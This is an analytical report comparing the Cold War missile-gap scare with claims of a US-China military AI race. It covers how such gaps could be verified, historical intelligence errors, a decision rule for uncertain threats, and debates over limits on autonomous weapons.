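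The two claims have also played different roles in elections. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and his presidential campaign, according to the JFK Library. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in "those very decisive weapons of war". On AI, Foreign Policy (2019) reported that Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, said in a debate that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China gain AI superiority.

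Kennedy, however, was attacking an administration that had good reason to answer him. On AI, the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer have both warned about falling behind China. They disagree about regulation, but neither party gains much by showing that the warnings are exaggerated. An inflated claim may therefore last longer than it would if one party had good reason to dispute it.

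### Why satellites could settle the missile question

Bird and Bird describe the early estimates as a collection of possibilities. Foreigners couldn't visit most of the Soviet Union, and the CIA had few well-placed agents there. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane and then from the Corona satellites narrowed the range of estimates until all but one of the intelligence agencies agreed.

The photographs were useful because they could show that missiles did not exist. An early Soviet ICBM needed a large launch site. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 50 launchers were scattered at random among all the possible sites, and that photographs covered half of those sites. The chance of photographing four or fewer launchers would be less than one in a billion. Analysts who saw only four could therefore rule out 50 without seeing the whole country. Real launchers were clustered, which makes the odds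 less extreme, but the same reasoning applies.

This method doesn't work for software. A targeting program can run on any suitable military computer, so failing to find the program is weak evidence that a military doesn't have it. A count would also go out of date quickly, because a unit that already has the computers can install a new program in a day. Learning to use it well takes much longer.

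Outsiders know far more about Chinese civilian AI than they knew about Soviet missiles, because they can download many of the models and test them. An exaggerated claim about a released model may be disproved within a month, but one about what AI a Chinese brigade has could last for years.

In 1960, a sceptic of the missile gap could also point to America's greater resources. The Arms Control Association notes that in later Cold War scares, Moscow often turned out to have been "struggling mightily merely to catch up". Sceptics today have no similar reason to doubt China's capacity. *The Arsenal of Democracy* calls for more American munitions "to close a widening missile gap", and that shortage could be real even if the United States leads in AI.

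AI also has no measure comparable to the number of missiles ready to fire, which people in 1960 used to judge whether the Soviets could win with a surprise attack. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, lists possible measures such as deployed systems, research spending and business adoption, and warns that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". Its own review found mixed results that pointed to an American lead.

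### What evidence could settle the AI question?

Four kinds of evidence could each do part of what the satellites did.

**Observed exercises** could show whether regular units train with AI and what happens when something goes wrong, such as jamming that cuts a drone swarm off from its operators. But commanders can script an exercise, or keep their best software switched off when they expect foreign observers. Seeing many ordinary units carry out the same manoeuvre would be more convincing than seeing one display.

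**Captured systems** let engineers examine a weapon's chips, sensors and sometimes its code. A drone that navigates without a satellite signal or a radio link must carry the means to do so, which engineers can look for. One drone doesn't show how many others exist, and its maker may have since updated the software. China isn't at war, so foreigners are more likely to recover drones it has sold abroad, which may be less capable than those its own military uses. They are very unlikely to recover a decision-support system, because it stays in a headquarters.

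Unit-level records would be the best evidence that a military has fielded an AI system. Training schedules, maintenance logs and error reports could show how many people use the system, how often it fails and whether officers follow its advice. A spy or hacker would probably have to steal these records, and the government that obtained them would seldom publish them. Officers may also falsify reports to please their superiors, and records from an elite brigade may not be typical of other units.

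Independent tests of AI models already exist, and laboratories can repeat them every few months. The tests don't cover China's unreleased models or any changes the PLA has made to the models it uses. They also can't show whether a tired officer at a busy command post would get a useful answer.

These sources would be most convincing together. For example, if model tests showed that a program could identify ships, stolen logs showed that 20 units used it, and observers watched those units find ships in bad weather, little doubt would remain about that capability. Submarine detection and cyber operations would need separate evidence. Even a very good intelligence service would therefore be more likely to settle the AI question one task at a time than to announce that the gap was closed.

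### Is it an arms race?

The missile gap comparison also assumes that the two countries are in an arms race, which several writers dispute. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security makes the most precise argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), using the scholar Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Two rivals are in an arms race if their competition makes both increase military spending abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year after inflation, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition".

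By Wallace's standard, the United States was not in an arms race at the height of the missile gap scare, because new defense spending authority barely grew in fiscal 1959 and fell in 1960. Yet the country was rushing several missiles into service, so a total budget can hide a race in one kind of weapon. The Pentagon's request for AI alone would meet his standard, since it rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, or about 31 percent a year. But fast growth from a small base is also weak evidence, so spending doesn't settle whether there is an arms race.

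Scharre also compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and quotes Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that the arms race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". He thinks civilian uses may matter more in the long run than weapons. Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that a country gains more from diffusion, the spread of a general-purpose technology through its economy, than from inventing the technology first. If so, counting breakthroughs is a poor way to tell who is ahead. Neither Scharre nor Ding denies that the two militaries compete, and Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) treats that competition as real but as only one part of the pursuit of AI.

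Other critics worry more about what the word "race" leads people to do. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separate the risks of the rhetoric from those of an actual race, and warn that these could include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also accept that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy. By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". In Transformer, one of his co-authors supports this by pointing out that China's AI+ Initiative, a national plan, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, and that Beijing has not moved to gather the country's computing power into a single project. This is good evidence against a publicly declared Chinese race to build artificial general intelligence. It doesn't rule out a secret effort, and it has little bearing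 on the PLA, which wants AI for narrower tasks.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach about four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. This weakens their case, because AI depends on those chips. They also say that a temporary lead brings minimal rewards, but this depends on when a crisis comes. American superiority in missiles was temporary, yet Washington could reveal it just as the 1961 Berlin crisis was nearing its peak.

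Defenders of the race frame believe that a small lead could grow. The Daily Signal's *AI Isn't the Future of Our National Security. It's the Present* holds that countries that act quickly will gain compounding advantages, while those that hesitate will fall behind permanently. This would be most plausible if AI systems could speed up building better ones. But Arbel and Tokson argue that shortages of hardware and power would probably slow such a process and let competitors catch up. Neither argument rests on a past case, because no country has yet had such a system to itself.

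A simpler defense is that governments believe they are in a race. According to *Is the World in an AI Arms Race?*, they all assume that the country with the most capable AI will rise to the top. If they act on that assumption, they are racing whether or not it is true.

Calling the rivalry a race doesn't commit anyone to going faster, either. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) uses the term to argue for restraint. He compares the rivalry with nuclear brinkmanship and says it lacks the doctrine and arms control that stabilized the Cold War. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) says traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence. One obvious reason is that Cold War treaties relied on satellites to count missiles, and software is hard to count.

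"Arms race" fairly describes some parts of the US-China rivalry, such as drones that each side builds to defeat the other's defenses, but it is misleading for language models that companies develop mainly to sell to office workers.

### What the missile gap can teach

The missile gap is a good reason to check whether a new warning comes from sources with a stake in it, compares figures that measure different things, or relies on forecasts of what is merely possible. But it can't show whether the warning is true. An article in War on the Rocks traces a "long and tortured pedigree" of false gaps from Kennedy's campaign to the 1970s, when a panel of outside experts known as Team B exaggerated the Soviet threat. This record is a good reason to ask for evidence, but lists of false alarms leave out the warnings that proved correct. A sceptic who relied on the missile gap alone would have been wrong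 about hypersonic glide vehicles, which China fielded years before the United States.

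## Is it safer to overestimate a rival than to underestimate one?

Overestimating a rival can look safer when missing a threat would do far more harm than responding needlessly. That difference in harm is a reason to prepare for an unlikely threat while still describing it as unlikely. During the Cold War, American intelligence officers often failed to separate how likely a threat was from how much it warranted preparation. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, writes that they leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they feared that an underestimate could end in defeat, while they thought an overestimate would only lead to excessive military preparation. People who want fewer safety checks on military AI make much the same argument about China.

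### Threats that American officials underestimated

The fear of underestimating a rival has a real basis.

| Case | What American officials expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | In 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most likely date and mid-1950 as the earliest | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
| Soviet long-range missiles | In 1965 Defense Secretary McNamara saw no sign that Moscow wanted a force as large as America's | The Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States by about 1970 |
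| Soviet biological weapons | Officials suspected illegal work but didn't know its scale | A scientist who defected in 1989 described a vast secret program |
| Iraq's nuclear program | In 1990 analysts commonly put an Iraqi bomb five to ten years away | After the 1991 war, inspectors found a much larger and more advanced program |
| China's nuclear warheads | In 2020 the Pentagon expected a stockpile in the low 200s to at least double within a decade | The Pentagon's count passed 400 in 2022 |

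Three weeks after the Soviet atomic test, CIA analysts still thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The agency then overcorrected. In August 1950 it estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs it could use against the United States, but Garthoff notes that the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

The Soviet biological program grew after Moscow signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Much of it operated under the cover of civilian research, so analysts could count little from satellite images. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made American officials suspicious, but they learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, fled to Britain. There is no numerical forecast in this case to compare with the program's actual size.

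American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began in January 1991, and inspectors later found more than 20. The Iraqis enriched uranium partly with an electromagnetic process that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Few analysts had expected anyone to revive it, which suggests mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will make the same choices as one's own side. The surprise of 1991 probably helps explain why the agencies confidently overestimated Iraq's weapons programs in 2002.

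The Pentagon quickly raised its forecasts of China's nuclear stockpile. In 2021 it predicted up to 700 warheads by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030, and in 2022 it predicted about 1,500 by 2035 if the pace continued. The 2020 forecast that the stockpile would "at least double" was technically correct, but readers would hardly have expected China to double it eight years early. Part of the jump may be a correction, because independent analysts already put the stockpile above 300 in 2020. Some physical evidence supported the higher forecasts. In 2021, outside researchers found hundreds of new missile silos in commercial satellite images, although silos can be empty. The forecasts could still prove too high. The Pentagon's 2025 report put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and noted slower production, but still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

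### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

After the missile gap, American officials expected the Soviet Union to settle for a smaller force than America's. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers with what the Soviet Union deployed. The forecasts, made from 1962 to 1971, came from the defense secretary's annual statements to Congress.

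| Weapon | Number of forecasts | Middle of the range, as a share of the actual number | Top of the range, as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 67% | 80% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 84% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | 98% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | 87% |

The middle of the range was too high in only two of the 51 forecasts, and even the top of the range was too low in 42. These averages make the missile forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles were already in place or under construction when officials made the forecasts. On Wohlstetter's adjusted figures, the Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBMs and twice as many submarine missiles as officials expected. Satellites could show what the Soviets were building but not what they would decide to build next. Officials' forecasts were much better for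 launchers already under construction, with an average error of 3 percent or less.

Wohlstetter partly blames the public embarrassment of the missile gap, which encouraged a swing to the opposite extreme. He also blames mirror-imaging. Many American strategists thought that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. The Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs in 1964 and 1965, but 570 by mid-1967.

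Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts are not 51 independent tests, since officials repeated similar assumptions about the same country year after year. The period also begins just after the missile gap estimates collapsed, when an overcorrection was most likely. In a reply printed with his *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974), Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two advocates of arms control, pointed out that he had counted missiles and ignored their quality. In the same years, officials expected the Soviets to have accurate missiles with several warheads earlier than they did. Officials also overestimated China. In 1967 McNamara said that China might test a long-range missile before the end of the year, but by Halperin and Stone's account it didn't do so until 1973.

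Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, added an example from memory in the same issue. In the early 1960s, American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would build a missile defense of about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and none that were clearly short-range. The United States had meanwhile put several separately aimed warheads on each of its new missiles, partly to get through the expected defense. Nitze thought this had helped persuade the Soviets not to build that defense. If so, the forecast was wrong partly because the United States acted on it.

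According to Halperin and Stone, American officials tended to be slow to believe that the Soviet Union could develop an advanced weapon, then too quick to assume that it could easily mass-produce one, and finally surprised by how long production lasted. This explains how the agencies could both overestimate and underestimate a single program. In the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963), they expected 250 to 325 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1964 and saw no evidence that Moscow was trying to match American numbers. Their short-term forecast was too high, because the Soviet force levelled off at 209 from 1963 to 1965, but that force later overtook the American one.

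### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics were accusing the intelligence agencies of underestimating the Soviet Union. One critic was the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House. In August 1975 its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis", in which outside experts would check whether the agencies' data supported different conclusions. CIA Director William Colby held the proposal off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it in 1976.

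The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes three outside panels. Two dealt with technical questions, and the committee found their exchanges with government analysts constructive. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous as Team B. In the part of its report republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), its members accused the intelligence agencies of treating deterrence as an alternative to preparing for nuclear war. They argued that Soviet leaders might see the two as complementary and believe they could fight and win such a war.

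The Senate committee accepted the idea of outside review but criticised the choice of members, who came from "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". It thought this had predetermined the outcome. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to produce a bleaker estimate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to find out why estimates had been misleading needed people who disagreed with them, just as a similar panel in 1962 might have needed sceptics of the missile gap. Moynihan's argument justifies using dissenters to find mistakes, but it doesn't show that their own forecasts are more reliable.

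The committee chose not to judge which group was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of two estimates without asking which is more accurate. Some of Team B's claims later became easy to check. Its members expected the Soviet Union to have produced "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers by early 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, puts the number deployed by then at 235. The article omits the word "perhaps" and compares production with deployment, but these probably don't explain such a large difference.

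Team B also claimed that the Soviets were working on a submarine that sonar could not easily detect, although it had found no evidence of one. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, hawks suggested that the failure to detect the submarine might mean it was already at sea. Kaufmann treats this kind of circular logic as a sign of threat inflation.

In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own assessments from 1974 to 1986 and concluded that they, too, had substantially overestimated the Soviet threat. Team B can't be the whole explanation, because the period began two years before it met. The Senate committee also rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had turned the 1976 estimate "around 180 degrees".

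During those years, many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American missiles in their silos. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, cites projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). He wrote on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that the United States had seriously overestimated what those missiles could do and that the window "never existed".

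### A rule for responding to uncertain threats

A simple calculation shows when the loss from missing a threat justifies acting on weak evidence. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the loss from a needless response and M the loss from missing a real threat.

| | Threat is real | Threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Government responds | 0 | F |
| Government does nothing | M | 0 |

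On average, responding costs (1 − p) × F and doing nothing costs p × M. The government should therefore respond when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If F is 1 and M is 9, the threshold is 0.10, so the government should respond even to some threats that are probably not real. If the response also provokes the rival or causes accidents, F might rise to 5, which would raise the threshold to 5 ÷ 14, or about 0.36. A threat with a probability of 20 percent would justify a response when F is 1, but not when F is 5.

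The rule assumes that the government can measure both kinds of harm on the same scale, that its response will work, and that responding won't change the probability of the threat. It also assumes that the government chooses only once, between two options.

The threshold of 0.36 also assumes that the extra harm from provocation and accidents occurs only when the threat is not real. Because the table assigns zero loss to a justified response, M must be the loss from a missed threat minus the loss from responding to it. Suppose a missed threat causes a loss of 10 units. If responding to a real threat causes a loss of 1, M is 9, as in the example. But if a response causes a loss of 5 whether or not the threat is real, M falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 0.50. The assumption may be roughly true of provoking a rival who would otherwise have stayed quiet, but accidents can happen in either case.

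### Is overestimating prudent?

The rule's low threshold already allows for the danger of missing a threat. Suppose analysts think a threat has a probability of 5 percent but report 20 percent to be safe. An official with a threshold of 10 percent will then respond even though 5 percent is below it, because the analysts and the official have both allowed for the same danger. Garthoff writes that policymakers were supposed to choose whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, but that analysts sometimes made the choice for them.

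Joseph Alsop, the columnist who said he had coined the phrase "missile gap", defended caution in his reply to Wohlstetter. He recalled that in October 1960 about 30 percent of the intelligence community still feared a gap. He wrote that doing nothing was like playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded, and that sensible people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

He treats the share of officials who feared a gap as the probability that one existed. He also equates a Soviet lead with national destruction, which would have required Soviet leaders to attack and succeed. If the chance of a gap was 30 percent and the chance of a successful attack given a gap was 5 percent, the overall risk was 1.5 percent. Even that might have justified an expensive response, since the possible loss was an entire country. But new weapons may make a rival more dangerous, while fire insurance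 doesn't make fires more likely.

How much they do so is disputed. History News Network describes interviews in which Soviet officials recalled feeling insecure even when the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, because they thought American intentions were aggressive. The officials also said they built large land-based missiles because these were cheaper and Soviet geography made submarines harder to deploy, reasons that had less to do with American behavior. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) rejects the assumption that rivals will hold back if the United States does. F therefore depends on the rival and the weapon, and nobody can assume it is always small.

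Overestimating a threat doesn't always lead to more preparation. Wohlstetter notes that McNamara decided against a large missile defense for American cities because he expected the Soviet missile force to grow, which would have made the defense futile. Conversely, the United States spent heavily on defenses against bombers in the 1950s, partly because early studies assumed that Soviet ICBMs would not arrive before the late 1960s. A more accurate forecast might have made the program look like a waste of money.

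### Choices that the rule leaves out

Governments can often choose a limited response instead of a full one or none. Suppose the threat has a probability of 30 percent, F is 5 and M is 9. The average harm is 2.7 from doing nothing and 3.5 from a full response, so under the rule, doing nothing is better. But if a limited response does a harm of 1 when it is needless and halves the harm when the threat is real, its average harm is about 2.1. In the late 1950s, for example, the United States could make its bombers harder to destroy by spreading them over more bases, which gave the Soviet Union no new weapon to fear.

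A false alarm also does less harm if a government responds in steps it can reverse. For example, it can design a weapon and prepare a factory before deciding whether to order large numbers. Waiting to order is dangerous only if the threat could arrive before the factory can produce enough weapons.

Better intelligence may be worth more than either choice. If p is 0.20, F is 5 and M is 9, doing nothing is the better option, with an average loss of 1.8. Perfect information would prevent that loss, so it would be worth up to 1.8. If a needless response caused a loss of only 1, responding would be the better option, with an average loss of 0.8, and the information would be worth at most 0.8. Checking first is therefore more valuable when responding is riskier, provided that the answer comes in time.

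An overestimate can also make a later underestimate more likely, because people may not believe the next warning. Wohlstetter writes that in the late 1960s and early 1970s, much of the public dismissed reports of new Soviet missiles as the Pentagon's annual scare tactics, although the missiles were real. The false alarm about the missile gap probably contributed to that disbelief.

### Why famous cases mislead

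People remember underestimates that end with a bomb going off or inspectors finding a secret factory, and overestimates that lead a government to spend a fortune or fight a war. Correct forecasts and mistakes that changed nothing attract little attention. A threat that never appeared is also hard to classify, because a response may have prevented it, as Nitze thought had happened with Soviet missile defenses. Writers choose from the remembered cases to support an argument, so lists of surprises or false alarms don't show how often estimates are too low or too high.

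The more systematic checks don't show a constant bias. Wohlstetter found that forecasts were too low from 1962 to 1971, while the CIA found that its assessments from 1974 to 1986 were too high. Both checks cover a single rival, and Wohlstetter counted only missiles and bombers. He concluded that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate and sometimes get it right.

Garthoff's list of lesser-known errors from the 1950s also includes both underestimates and overestimates. The agencies underestimated Soviet military spending, medium bombers and uranium production, and overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers and all-weather fighters. They underestimated Soviet military manpower early in the decade and overestimated it at the end. None of these errors had much influence on American policy, which is probably why they are less well known.

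## How is competition with China used against limits on autonomous weapons?

The clearest official example of using China to argue against limits on autonomous weapons is the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the United States not to join a global ban. The United States has since opposed a binding treaty, and in 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its own rules, but it is less clear how much competition with China influenced either decision.

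The full argument has four premises:

1. China is close to the United States in military AI, or ahead.
2. China will not accept a limit, or will not keep it.
3. The limit would cost American forces useful capability or speed.
4. That loss would outweigh the harm the limit prevents.

Whether China would cheat matters for a treaty but not for the Pentagon's own rules, which have never bound China. Anyone who wants to loosen those rules has to show that the rules do more harm than good. The military balance can also be used to argue for or against limits, because a country that is behind in a weapon has more to gain from banning it than a country that is ahead.

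### The Commission's case against a ban

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commissioners' final report, gives several reasons for opposing a ban. States had discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, so a treaty might restrict weapons the United States already had. The chapter argues that nobody could verify compliance. Commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mainly put pressure on countries that obey international law. Allies that joined without the United States might also find it harder to fight alongside American forces.

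The commissioners relied on all four premises. They thought China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They warned that AI would "compress decision time frames" until people could not respond quickly enough alone, according to the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. They concluded that the problems with a ban outweighed its benefits.

But they accepted some limits. They agreed that human judgment must be involved in decisions to kill, and they left open the possibility of regulating particular types of weapon once states could verify compliance. They rejected a rule that a person must authorize every step of an attack, which they thought might lead commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons. They also wanted regular talks with China about the risks of military AI.

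An article in East Asia Forum (2021) immediately criticized the advice, urging President Biden to ignore it and find a new way to keep algorithms from replacing human judgment in war.

American diplomats have continued to oppose a binding treaty, but that does not mean they cite China as a reason. At the UN conference of November 2026, the American delegation mentioned China for a different purpose, saying that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting.

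### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists summarised the directive's aim as reducing failures that could lead a weapon to attack something it should not, whether through human error, faulty software or an enemy cyberattack.

Designers must let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use it. This is a human control requirement, a rule that people must exercise a stated degree of judgment or control over the use of force. The word "appropriate" leaves the degree open, so an operator may decide where and when to switch a weapon on without approving each shot. Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before fielding, and developers must test it again if they change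 how it operates.

The directive also allows exceptions. Human-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review if they fire at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need, although the legal review still applies. So an official who believes that China's progress has made a weapon urgent can already seek a waiver to move faster, without rewriting the policy.

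The Pentagon's January 2023 revision of its directive on autonomy in weapons systems lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. It quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, as saying, "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." Garamone (2023) wrote in a Pentagon news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core had not changed.

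On June 5, 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. He complained in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while "our competitors" had deployed AI and autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum gives no evidence for this accusation. China is the obvious candidate, but the memorandum never names it, so its argument from competition is not a clear case of citing China.

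Trump told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI thoroughly and keep it reliable and controllable, so he did not plainly order weaker rules. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the rules by early December.

The order started a debate about how much to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the definitions without replacing them. A Senate panel approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

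### Is China close or ahead?

The United States leads in frontier models and in experience with military AI, while China leads in making drones. It isn't publicly known whose drones are better at finding and attacking targets on their own in combat, which is the most relevant comparison for autonomous weapons. China is plausibly close, but nobody has shown publicly that it is ahead.

The Commission's main Chinese example was the Blowfish A3, an export drone. The Commission noted that its manufacturer, Ziyan, advertised it as capable of autonomous, lethal strikes. A company that sells armed drones has a good reason to make that claim, and an advertisement doesn't show that the drone works as promised or that PLA units have it.

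### Would China accept a limit?

UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats told the convention's expert group that they wanted a new protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development.

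Their definition was also very narrow. In a working paper that month, China listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- They work without human intervention or control throughout the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn by themselves and can develop abilities beyond what people expected.

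In 2022 China used much the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and said that others could be acceptable if they stayed under human control. A swarm that chose its own targets would therefore not be banned if an operator could call it back. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target would already break the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. China could therefore accept this ban without giving up any militarily useful weapon.

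China has accepted one limit that the commissioners thought doubtful. In 2021 they recommended seeking a Chinese pledge that only people would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, but reported that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated. In November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over that decision. Their statement includes no means of verification and doesn't apply to conventional weapons, so it is weak evidence of what China would accept for drones.

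The General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Abstained |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Abstained |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained |

The 2025 totals come from the official library record for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). That record also lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, which conflicts with its roll call. In October 2026, 163 states supported the next resolution in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

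These votes only roughly indicate what a state would sign. The 2025 text called on the convention's members to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), so voting for it did not commit a state to a ban. Still, the United States moved into opposition between 2024 and 2025, while China continued to abstain.

A separate 2025 resolution dealt with the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The opponents included France and Israel but not China.

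China has been inconsistent about voluntary commitments. It endorsed the call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, but C4ISRNET noted that China was missing from the declaration on military AI that the United States launched there. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the final declaration of the February 2026 REAIM summit in Spain. Of the 85 countries present, 35 did, including Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine.

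### The November 2026 review conference

The commissioners' complaint about definitions had weakened by the time of the convention's review conference. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A text agreed in expert talks is not yet a treaty definition, but it shows that agreement on a definition was possible.

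The conference opened in Geneva on November 16 and ended early on November 21. Most states wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so any member could block that mandate, and the members settled for a weaker text. Over the next two years, government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members agreed on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open".

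Russia led the opposition to a binding treaty. The United States also resisted one, although diplomats told the Guardian that its delegates, unlike Russia's, had looked for a text everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), also citing the Guardian, reports that China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one.

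So the conference does not support the claim that China would refuse any treaty. But it is only weak evidence that China would accept one, because Russia's objections let China sound open without having to agree to anything. A protocol that used China's five conditions would also be very different from the one most campaigners want.

### Would China keep its word?

The commissioners pointed out that China and Russia had published nothing equivalent to Directive 3000.09, and that their review procedures were secret "if they exist at all". Secrecy makes cheating harder to detect, but it doesn't show that China would cheat. Their example of reckless deployment was Russia's use of ground robots that performed badly in Syria. The commissioners often discussed the two countries together, which made the case against China look stronger than it was.

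A better reason for doubt is that China put missiles on the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea after Xi said in 2015 that it had no intention of militarizing them. Xi's statement was a spoken assurance, not a treaty, but an unverified promise about software might be no more reliable.

The strongest part of the argument against a ban is that compliance would be hard to verify. Suppose two drones have the same camera, computer and explosive charge. One sends a picture to an operator and waits for permission to attack, while the other attacks at once. An inspector could not tell them apart from the outside, and the difference might be a setting that a technician can change after the inspector leaves. To check properly, inspectors would need access to the code at short notice. The commissioners thought states would refuse because the code could reveal how to defeat the weapon.

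A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let G be what the United States gains if both countries keep a ban, L what it loses if it keeps the ban alone, and q the probability that China keeps it. If having no treaty counts as zero, joining is worthwhile when

q > L ÷ (G + L)

If G is 1 and L is 3, the United States should join only if it is more than 75 percent confident that China will comply. If better inspections or a quick way to leave the treaty reduced L to 1, that threshold would fall to 50 percent. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores a treaty's effect on other countries. It also assumes that China's choice doesn't depend on America's.

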